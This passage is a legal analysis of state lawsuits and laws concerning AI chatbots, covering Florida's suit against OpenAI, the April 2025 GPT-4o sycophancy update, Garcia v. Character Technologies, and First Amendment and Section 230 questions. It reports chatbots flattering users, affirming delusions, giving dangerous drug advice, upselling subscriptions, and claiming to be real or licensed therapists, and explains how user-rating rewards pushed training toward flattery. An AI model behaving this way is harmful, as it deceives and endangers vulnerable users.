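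Florida's main example of flattery is the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe during long conversations with ChatGPT that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. When he asked whether it was only role-playing, ChatGPT replied, "No, I'm not role-playing—and you're not hallucinating this." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

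Florida says this was deliberate, because longer conversations give OpenAI more training data and more paying subscribers. The evidence for that motive is thin so far. Much of the complaint relies on news articles and published research, so Florida still needs internal documents showing that someone there wanted the flattery or knowingly tolerated it.

### Advertising, silence and the chatbot's own words

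The state laws treat OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT differently from its silence about known flaws. ChatGPT's own false statements are the hardest to bring under those laws.

| | Example from Florida's complaint | Coverage in the eight states |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about the product | ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Clear, if the claim is specific enough to be false |
| Silence about known flaws | Advertisements that don't mention invented answers | Express in at least five states, usually with a requirement of intent |
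| False statements by the product | Telling a teenager that two drugs were safe to combine | Uncertain, and strongest if the statement helps to sell something |

The consumer fraud laws of Arizona, Arkansas, Iowa and West Virginia prohibit concealing or omitting a material fact if the seller intends others to rely on the omission. Kansas prohibits a "willful failure to state a material fact". Idaho, Montana and Nebraska have broader bans on deceptive practices, which can cover a misleading omission. In several of these states, the attorney general can win without showing that anyone was misled.

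These laws come closer to a duty to volunteer facts than the ordinary rules for sellers do. But the fact must be material, and in the four states with a rule on intent, a court must be able to infer that the company wanted people to buy or use the product without knowing that fact.

The laws of those four states also concern conduct connected with a sale or an advertisement. They fit a misleading promise on OpenAI's website better than an answer ChatGPT gives months after someone signs up. They are also harder to apply to free accounts, because those users buy nothing. Florida argues under its own law that these users pay with "valuable consumer data".

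Brooks's conversations suggest a way around the problem. According to Florida, ChatGPT told him that he needed a paid subscription to work out his theory fully, and he bought one immediately. A false statement that persuades someone to pay for the product is very close to a sales pitch, even if a model wrote it. Sam Nelson, a teenager, died after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom with Xanax. That advice did not persuade him to pay for anything, so a state could more easily challenge it as an unfair practice, or as evidence that OpenAI's own safety claims were false.

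More directly, Florida's list of unfair practices also includes offering a product that "falsely represents itself as having human emotions" to win users' trust. If a court accepts this argument, the company would be responsible for what its chatbot claims about itself, but Florida would still have to prove that the claim is false.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of ChatGPT flattering users followed an update to GPT-4o, its default model at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and within days users were posting examples. One said he told ChatGPT that he had stopped taking his medication, and it answered, "I am so proud of you, and I honor your journey." Another showed it praising a joke business that sold excrement on a stick and suggesting a $30,000 investment. Altman admitted on April 27 that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y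 and annoying". OpenAI began withdrawing the update the next day.

The company explained what had gone wrong in posts on April 29 and May 2. After a model has learned to write from a large amount of text, OpenAI trains it further by scoring its replies. The scores, called reward signals, come from several sources, and the model learns to produce replies that earn a high total. The April update included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI concluded that the changes, which had each looked useful separately, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

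User ratings can tip training toward flattery even when they make up a minority of the total score. In an invented example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main training signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users give them 0.4 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favors candor. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the candid reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favors flattery.

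OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But none of the checks that could stop a release tested specifically for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for the model prohibited it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some of the experts who tried the new version by hand thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

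OpenAI also hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. A user who found ChatGPT more enthusiastic about her plans that weekend had no way of knowing that the update was the reason. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even without firm numbers, and to tell users more about updates.

OpenAI describes the sycophancy as a mistake, which contradicts Florida's description of it as a feature designed to manipulate people. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update supports its account. But the company chose to reward what users liked and released the update after its testers had expressed doubts, which looks more like carelessness than fraud.

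Florida links GPT-4o's flattery to several deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide on April 11. The withdrawn update came out two weeks later, so it can't have played any part in his death. Brooks's conversations took place mostly in May, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version, so they are poor evidence about the April update but good evidence that withdrawing it did not solve the problem. A state that bases its case on the few days in April when the update was live will have to explain what was wrong with the model before and after them.

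### Why it matters what OpenAI knew

A company can't conceal a flaw it doesn't know about, and its knowledge also affects other parts of these cases. Idaho's law applies if a company knew, or with due care should have known, that it was engaging in a listed deceptive practice. Arizona and Florida impose civil penalties only for willful violations, which include those where the company should have known better.

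The states can use OpenAI's posts to show when the company knew that GPT-4o was capable of harmful flattery. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing this after April 29, 2025. In the passage that Florida quotes, it conceded that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." A group of attorneys general later wrote to OpenAI and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Each of these events made it riskier for OpenAI to promise, without qualification, that ChatGPT was safe.

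However, the posts also help OpenAI. It's hard to accuse a company of hiding a flaw that it described publicly and in some detail within a week. The states could reply that few parents read technical posts on a company blog, and that OpenAI's advertisements didn't mention the flaw. Their case would be stronger if they had a fact that OpenAI never published, such as how often later models flattered users in internal tests. Florida claims that OpenAI hid material of this kind. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings".

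If OpenAI's candid posts become the main evidence against it, other companies may decide to withdraw bad updates quietly and explain nothing. Courts usually refuse to let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, so as not to discourage repairs, but that rule protects the repair more clearly than a public explanation of the fault. A judge could reduce the problem by imposing a smaller penalty on a company that disclosed the fault promptly.

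### New Mexico's case against Meta

The states are following a method that worked against Meta. New Mexico sued the company in 2023 over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. The state's Unfair Practices Act covers false or misleading statements that a company knowingly makes in connection with selling goods or services. New Mexico therefore argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing that they weren't.

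In March 2026 a jury agreed and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The Act allows at most $5,000 per violation, so this implies at least 75,000 violations. New Mexico had left a separate public nuisance claim for a judge to decide. Under such a claim, a company can be made to pay for repairing a harm to the community, whereas penalties punish past violations. In August, the judge ordered a further $567 million in relief, bringing the total to $942 million, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

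The same month, Meta agreed to a settlement with nearly every state, which could cost it up to $18 billion. Levy reports that the settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and requires stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Iowa had also used the theory against Meta. In *Attorney General Brenna Bird Announces Lawsuit Against Meta for Harming Iowa Children*, the Iowa Attorney General's Office accused the company of telling parents that Instagram was safe while knowing that it harmed children.

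In one respect, the states have a stronger case than New Mexico had against Meta, because ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model, whereas much of the danger on Instagram came from other users. But New Mexico had internal Meta documents to show the jury, and the states suing OpenAI have not yet shown that they have anything comparable. "Safe" is also harder to test for a product that answers almost any question. A state can count how many strangers contact a test account that appears to belong to a child, but to show that ChatGPT is unsafe, it would have to decide which questions to ask and how many bad answers are too many.

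More cases may follow. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* also reports that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI over product safety and privacy, and that British Columbia sued in September over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

### How OpenAI answers

OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young people and that states should make rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". In August, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with parental controls and stricter safeguards. The company says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

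That average doesn't address the states' complaint, which is about heavy users. If 99 teenagers use ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one uses it for eight hours, the average is still under 15 minutes.

OpenAI will probably argue that people who came to harm were already in crisis before they opened ChatGPT. That would be a serious obstacle in a family's lawsuit, but it matters less when an attorney general seeks penalties for deceptive advertising, because a company can violate the law before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI has since added safeguards, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. These changes can't excuse an earlier false statement, but they give a judge less reason to order changes now. OpenAI is also likely to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies, though this defense is weaker for its advertising.

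OpenAI's best defense against the deception claims may be that its promises were too vague to be false. "Built with safety in mind" describes an intention, and few people would take the line about pocket experts literally. Altman has also said publicly that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits. Bird quoted this against him, but a company that says this is not promising perfect safety. OpenAI can also point to the notice in ChatGPT that it can make mistakes, as it did successfully in the Walters case. The states' strongest answer is to focus on specific claims, especially about health and teenagers, and on whether a small notice corrects them. Courts in several of these states look to the FTC's interpretation of deception, under which fine print may not be enough.

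None of the eight courts appears to have ruled on these arguments yet, and neither does Florida's.

### Could an injunction create a duty of candor?

Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports a maximum of $50,000 per violation in the October suits and says the states want OpenAI to delete user data. The orders about future conduct could matter more to users than the money.

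EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Florida asks the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. OpenAI could obey such an order by dropping the word "safe" from its advertising. Users would see fewer false claims but learn nothing new about the product.

A court can go further and order a company to correct a false belief it created. Listerine's maker had advertised it for decades as a cold remedy. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit upheld an FTC order that made the company state in its next $10 million of advertising that Listerine would not help prevent colds or sore throats. A similar order might require OpenAI to tell users that ChatGPT tends to agree with them and is unreliable about medicines. That would be a duty to volunteer material facts, though imposed on one company as a remedy for past deception. The warning-label experiment suggests that such a disclosure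 would do little to weaken the flattery's effect.

It would probably help more for a court to require OpenAI to test each significant update for sycophancy, publish the results and hold back any version that did markedly worse than the last. Such an order would have required a test that OpenAI didn't have when it released the April 2025 update. An injunction has to be specific enough for a company to know when it is violating it, so a judge couldn't just order OpenAI "not to flatter" users and would have to name the tests. OpenAI's own promises from 2025 would make a good first draft of the order, since the company would struggle to argue that they are impossible to keep.

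Such an order would most help the woman who asks, "You agree with me, don't you?", because it would address chatbots that endorse bad plans more directly than any other government action so far. The order could also help with "Can I stop my medication?" if the tests included people who say they have already stopped. It would help less with "Why do you want me to stay?" Florida alleges that OpenAI profits from prolonging conversations, but the data disclosures Florida seeks, as EPIC describes them, concern minors, so an adult would still have to work out the company's motive herself.

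One request has little to do with candor. The eight states reportedly want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. A judge in a consumer case will want to know which false statement the ban would remedy, and the states may have trouble naming one.

A settlement is at least as likely as a court order, given how the states' litigation against Meta ended. It could include terms that a judge would hesitate to impose, such as publishing test results, which a court might not be able to order. But it would bind only OpenAI, so it wouldn't cover the woman's companion app, which another company makes. Meta's settlement didn't cover its competitors either, but Levy notes that once Meta had accepted stricter protections for children, it quickly urged them to do the same.

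## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the limits on compelling accuracy

OpenAI is likely to raise a First Amendment defense against the states, which depends on a chatbot's replies being speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they are in Garcia, a lawsuit over a boy's death, and the parties settled before an appeals court ruled on the question. If other courts treat the replies as speech, states could probably still require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and forbid them from falsely claiming to hold a license. States would have more trouble requiring accurate medical answers, and the most trouble forbidding flattery.

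### A mother's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones* and came to feel he was in love with one of them. He also talked to a character described as a "licensed CBT therapist". He quit his school basketball team and spent more time alone. His parents took him to a human therapist, who didn't know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024.

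Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the rest go forward, including negligence, product liability and deceptive practices. Judge Anne Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so her order doesn't establish that the app caused the death.

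### Are the replies speech?

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what its characters say. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights. She cited a case in which the U.S. Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men the law kept from buying beer.

But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and for this it relied mainly on comparisons with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects. Conway wanted to know how a chatbot resembles them. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas, and she thought the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model do the same.

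Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett wrote that a company makes an expressive choice when it programs an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, or an AI tool left to determine what is hateful, because perhaps no human has chosen to express anything in those cases. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like those cases and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it is speech.

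Critics quickly objected to the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that it is wrong, and the free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis cursory. One critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that if chatbot output is not protected as speech, a government could order chatbots to recognize only two genders.

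The critics have a good point, since a reader can get an idea from a sentence regardless of what produced it. Conway herself quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment refers to "speech," not "speakers." But treating the output as speech wouldn't make Character Technologies immune from liability. Newspapers have full First Amendment protection and still pay damages for some false statements. In Walters v. OpenAI, the Georgia court analyzed ChatGPT's false statement under ordinary defamation law, including its constitutional limits. OpenAI won, but a plaintiff with better evidence could have won under the same rules.

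### What else the judge decided

Conway treated the app as a product "so far as" Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms. This distinction lets a plaintiff avoid the rule that defeated the mushroom pickers in *Winter*, but only for some complaints. If a companion tells a user that she can stop her antidepressant, its answer looks like expression. Her lawyer would have to argue that the defect was the company's failure to recheck the model's accuracy after giving it a new personality, and a judge might still treat that as a complaint about what the companion said.

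The negligence ruling is more useful to an injured user. Custody is the usual basis for a duty to prevent suicide, and Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of her son. Judge Conway still found a duty, because Florida law imposes one on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. The California pastors in *Nally* avoided liability because they had no special relationship with the young man they counseled. Under Florida's approach, an injured user may not need to prove such a relationship.

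On deception, Conway pointed to characters that insisted they were real people and others labeled "Psychologist" or "Therapist". She noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that her son believed the therapist characters were licensed, but the claim survived because Garcia had alleged that he believed the characters were real. A user who sues over a false answer to "Are you a licensed therapist?" should therefore allege that she believed the answer, an allegation Pennsylvania's medical board doesn't have to make.

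Garcia's unjust enrichment claim alleged that the company used her son's data to keep him in conversation and so obtain more data for its models. The company answered that he had received the app's premium features in return. Conway wasn't ready to call this a fair exchange. Her ruling suggests that a user's attention and data can count as something the company took from him, though she did not order the company to explain the exchange.

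### The settlement and the cases since

As a defendant in federal court, Character Technologies had no automatic right to appeal the order immediately. It sought an early appeal on the speech question, and FIRE supported it with a *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Legal scholar Eric Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway limited her holding with the words "at this stage", so the company could have raised the argument again with more evidence.

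Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026, that Duffy described for CNN. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that the filings did not disclose the terms and that judges still had to approve them. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

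No ruling in 2026 appears to have gone further on whether a chatbot's own words are speech. The closest development is in a social media case. On June 9, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, a California judge refused to overturn a jury verdict that held Meta and YouTube liable for harming a minor, although the companies had argued that the First Amendment and Section 230 barred the claims. That judge had a full trial record, which Conway did not, but much of what users see on those platforms comes from other people.

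The coordinated California cases against OpenAI could produce the first appellate answer for chatbots. They also raise again the question of whether a chatbot is a product, because OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service" (National Law Review). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a murder and suicide (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He was deciding whether the state cases would resolve all the claims, so his ruling offers little guidance on speech.

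### Four Supreme Court cases

If chatbot output is speech, the strength of its protection depends on the kind of rule the state adopts. Courts use several tests:

| Test | Typical rule | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A ban or mandate that targets speech for its content, especially its viewpoint | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A limit on truthful advertising, or a rule about conduct that affects speech incidentally | The rule serves a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary |
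| Review of factual disclosures | A required fact about the seller's own service | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome |
| Little or no protection | Fraud and misleading advertising | The statement meets the legal definition |

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, introduced himself at a public meeting in 2007 as a retired Marine who had received the Medal of Honor. He had never served. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made such lies a crime. Six justices agreed on the result, though only four joined the main opinion. Those four rejected the idea that false statements are unprotected just because they are false, but they left in place laws against fraud, perjury and impersonating officials. They also said the government may punish lies told to obtain money or other valuable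 things.

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of his services.

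In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court found that two notices California required of pregnancy centers were probably unconstitutional. Licensed centers, many of which opposed abortion, had to post a notice about state programs that included abortion. Unlicensed centers had to say that they had no license and no licensed medical provider. The Court refused to recognize "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection, but it said states may still regulate professional conduct that involves speech, as in malpractice and informed consent.

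The second notice in *NIFLA* resembles the rule that would require a chatbot to disclose, before the user asks, that it is not a licensed therapist. The Court objected to how California had written the requirement. A center with a billboard reading "Choose life" would have had to add a 29-word statement, in large type and in as many as 13 languages. California also had no evidence that women were mistaking the centers for licensed clinics. A state defending a similar rule for chatbots could begin its evidence with Pennsylvania's conversation with Emilie and the five false license numbers that Spotlight PA collected.

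Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor, challenged Colorado's ban on therapy that tries to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 in her favor. Chiles only talks with her clients, and the Court rejected Colorado's argument that it was regulating professional conduct. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that the law allowed a counselor to affirm a client's identity but not to help change it, which the Court regarded as viewpoint discrimination. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a state may not "enforce orthodoxy in thought or speech" (Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026)).

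The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny instead of striking the law down, though SCOTUSblog reports that it strongly hinted the law would fail. Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, warning that the decision "opens a dangerous can of worms" for state regulation of medicine (Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law*). A passage quoted in CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban* suggests that even malpractice liability may now be in doubt.

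*Chiles* helps chatbot operators. If a licensed therapist's words to a young patient are speech, it is hard to see why a companion chatbot's words to an adult would be mere conduct. But the Court was protecting a counselor who had her own views, and a company may have no view on whether a user should stop taking an antidepressant. The company would have to rely more on the user's right to hear the chatbot's answer.

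### An AI notice

The notice "You are talking to an AI" states a fact about the company's own product that the company knows to be true, and displaying it costs almost nothing. A state could defend the notice under *Zauderer* and cite the sales-call experiment as evidence that the fact matters to customers.

An operator would answer that *Zauderer* concerned an advertisement, whereas a companion's messages are the service itself, and that users already know the companion is an AI. *NIFLA* gives this argument some force because it requires the state to have a real problem to solve. The warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues also helps the operator if the state claims that notices make people less susceptible to flattery, but it doesn't help much if the state only wants to keep people from mistaking a machine for a person.

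No court appears to have ruled yet on a First Amendment challenge to a companion chatbot law. The industry has instead challenged warning labels on social media. The trade group NetChoice sued over a Colorado law that requires platforms to show minors messages about the health effects of social media, and a federal judge blocked the law on November 6, 2025. Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025) reports that the court applied strict scrutiny and expected the law to fail. Colorado appealed, and in May 2026 a bipartisan group of 18 attorneys general defended the messages as "fact-based notices", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026).

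NetChoice has since challenged similar labels in California (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*) and New York. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the New York law as forcing websites to display state-written messages that discourage people from using the sites.

These laws are more vulnerable than an AI notice because scientists disagree about how much social media harms young people, while nobody disputes that Replika is software. A chatbot notice becomes harder to defend as it goes beyond stating that the chatbot is software. Washington's hourly reminders for minors, for example, are partly meant to curb overuse. Some courts have applied *Zauderer* to purposes besides preventing deception, as the D.C. Circuit did in 2014 when it upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, but Washington would have to justify the repetition. The North Carolina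 bill's statement that a chatbot can't feel emotions would be even harder to defend as "uncontroversial". The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado, will probably address some of these points in the social media case, and its ruling would matter for Colorado's chatbot notices, which start in January.

A short disclosure of how the company makes money should be about as easy to defend as the AI notice. It concerns the terms of the service even more directly, and it would give the woman part of the answer to "Why do you want me to stay?" A state would be wise to require the company to disclose facts, such as whether it trains on her conversations, rather than call its own product manipulative.

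### False licenses

Character Technologies could compare Emilie to Alvarez, who lied about his credentials in conversation and gained nothing from it. Emilie's lie was part of a fiction on a free account. A law that prohibited every fictional doctor would also cover much harmless role-play. Pennsylvania's rule requires no intent to deceive and no victim, and the two justices who supplied the deciding votes in *Alvarez* were more willing to accept laws that require some specific harm.

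The state has the better argument. *Alvarez* left laws against impersonation in place, and false commercial speech has no constitutional protection. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court again recognized fraud as an exception, according to Free Speech Center's *Chiles v. Salazar*. The exchange is commercial even when the account is free, because the company earns money from data or hopes to sell a subscription.

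The *Alvarez* opinion also assumed that other people could expose a lie by answering it. Alvarez spoke at a public meeting, and anyone who doubted him could have checked. A user who privately asks a companion chatbot about its license hears only the chatbot's answer. A state could reduce the risk of losing in court by banning only false claims made in response to sincere questions or in connection with real health advice. Such a ban would not cover medical dramas.

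### Accurate health answers

Suppose a state forbids chatbots to encourage anyone to stop taking a prescribed drug. The rule would protect the woman, but it would still let a chatbot encourage her to keep taking the drug, so it would ban only one side of the question. After *Chiles*, an operator would call that viewpoint discrimination. The operator could also argue that some patients *should* stop their medication, and that official medical advice has sometimes been wrong.

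A second version of the law could require an operator to take reasonable care that its chatbot's factual statements about medicines are accurate. It would apply equally whether the chatbot wrongly told a user to stop taking a medicine or to continue. This is closer to the neutral law that Kagan and Sotomayor had in mind. The state would still be regulating speech because of its content, but it could argue that it was requiring care in a product rather than prescribing an opinion. Utah's testing policy for therapy chatbots is a reasonable model, and it is easier to defend because it is optional.

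Operators would object that someone must still decide which answers count as accurate. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) makes this objection to the FTC's proposed policy on accuracy, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The objection is strong where experts disagree, but much weaker for the claim that everyone can safely stop an antidepressant overnight. Courts have always had to decide medical facts in malpractice cases, and the Court in *NIFLA* assumed they would continue to.

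A rule also looks much more like censorship if it applies before a chatbot speaks. The North Carolina bill would require a state license before a chatbot could discuss health at all, whereas an injured user who sues for negligence has to prove that a particular statement was false, that the company was careless and that she was hurt. Negligence claims under section 311 of the *Restatement* therefore have the best chance of surviving, although the "gentle tug" of the First Amendment that the Ninth Circuit described in the mushroom case would still weigh against them. A state that wants to act before anyone is hurt could require companies to test their chatbots without dictating what the chatbots say.

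### Flattery

A ban on agreeing with users would be the hardest rule to defend. "I think your plan is brave" is an opinion. If the state lets a chatbot call the woman's plan reckless but not brave, it favors one viewpoint, much as Colorado did with Chiles. Some users also want encouragement, and they have a right to hear it. The Supreme Court said in its 2011 decision on video games that basic free-speech principles don't change with a new medium, and Techdirt makes this point against the FTC's proposal.

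But a sycophantic model doesn't hold the view that the plan is brave. It would probably have agreed with her if she had called the same plan a mistake, and a rule against that kind of inconsistency would favor neither side. Barrett's doubts also apply most strongly to this kind of model, because training on thumbs-up ratings makes it very similar to her example of an algorithm that gives each user whatever it predicts the user will like. So courts may give flattery that comes from training on ratings less protection than most chatbot output, even though a direct ban on flattery looks harder to defend than most rules.

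A company could strengthen its claim to protection by writing down the character it wants its model to have and training the model to match, because the character would then look like an author's choice. However, this would also make the company more clearly responsible for what the character says. If the company had written "always support the user's decisions", plaintiffs could use that instruction as strong evidence against it.

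A state would do better to regulate how companies test their models than what the models may say. It could require operators to publish how consistently their models judge the same dispute when each side describes it. Even this carries some legal risk, because in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The court found that the reports would have required companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A consistency score is closer to a plain fact, but companies would argue about which test measures consistency fairly.

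### Section 230 and the model's own words

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides, so it does not protect companies for content they helped create. When a companion chatbot tells a user that she can stop her medication, the operator's model, rather than the user, generated that advice.

Character Technologies didn't use Section 230 as a defense against Garcia. One expert told Fortune (2025) that this was a kind of recognition that the law probably doesn't cover chatbots, but that no court had settled the question. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2023 would have settled it by excluding generative AI from Section 230.

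The court decisions so far mostly concern AI that handles other people's content. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a 2024 ruling that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, in 2024 and 2026, a federal court in Northern California found that using generative AI to enhance or rewrite advertisements might not be protected. A chatbot that writes a reply from scratch contributes more than a tool that improves somebody else's advertisement. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that judges are growing more reluctant to dismiss generative AI cases on Section 230 grounds.

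Operators have a better argument when users shape the reply. A law professor quoted in Reason suggests that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". A reporter told Replika's character that it was a doctor before it gave a false license number, so the reporter supplied part of the lie. Sycophancy raises a similar problem. If the woman writes that it is safe to stop her drug suddenly and her companion agrees, the false claim was originally hers, but the endorsement came from the company's model.

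User-made characters are another mixed case, because Section 230 may cover a description like Emilie's. But Garcia alleged that custom characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. If so, Section 230 shouldn't protect everything a character says just because a user wrote a two-line description of it.

A company that invokes both Section 230 and the First Amendment may have to argue that its chatbot's replies are someone else's information and also its own expression. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and so fell outside Section 230. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) argues that companies that lose Section 230 protection should gain First Amendment protection, but concedes that an August 2026 ruling by Judge Edward Davila casts doubt on whether courts will agree.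 A company could lose both defenses if a court decides that its model wrote the words and that nobody expressed anything by them. It could try to avoid the contradiction by relying only on its users' right to listen, as Character Technologies did.

### Federal override of state laws

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace differing state AI laws with a national policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan). It also called for a proposal that Congress pass a law overriding state AI laws.

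The FTC had 90 days to issue its proposal on AI accuracy but took more than six months, releasing it in July 2026. The proposal cites Colorado's AI Act as an example of a state law that might lead a company to deceive users. By July, Colorado had already repealed the rules on "algorithmic discrimination" that the order criticized (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

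The proposal gives companies little help against the states. Federal law generally overrides a state law if Congress says so, if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. The Federal Trade Commission Act has no clause that overrides state AI laws. The International Center for Law & Economics told the agency that it knew of no state AI law that would prevent a company from also obeying the Act, and thought the argument about obstruction was even weaker. Because the FTC accepts disclosure as a possible cure for deception, a company could follow the state law and tell users that it does.

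Others reached similar conclusions. Jung (2026), in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, doubted the FTC's power to preempt state law before the agency had published anything. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* finds no serious argument for overriding state law in the proposal that followed. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* treats the proposal as a guide to the FTC's enforcement priorities that leaves the main legal questions open. Even a final version would be a policy statement, so courts wouldn't have to accept its reading of the law.

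The FTC's objection also fits poorly with a duty of candor, because a state that required companion chatbots to answer correctly about antidepressants would be changing *false* outputs. The objection fits better with rules that make a chatbot withhold true information, such as Washington's restriction on describing methods of self-harm, though few users would feel deceived by that restriction.

Congress could pass a statute that cancels the state notices and the rights to sue that come with them, which the FTC probably can't do. It could also set a national minimum and let states go further. Under the executive order, the proposal to Congress should leave state child-safety laws in place, which would preserve many of the rules on manipulative goodbyes but not the ones that protect adults. Congress has not passed such a law, so Colorado, Oregon and Washington can start enforcing theirs on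 January 1 unless a court stops them.
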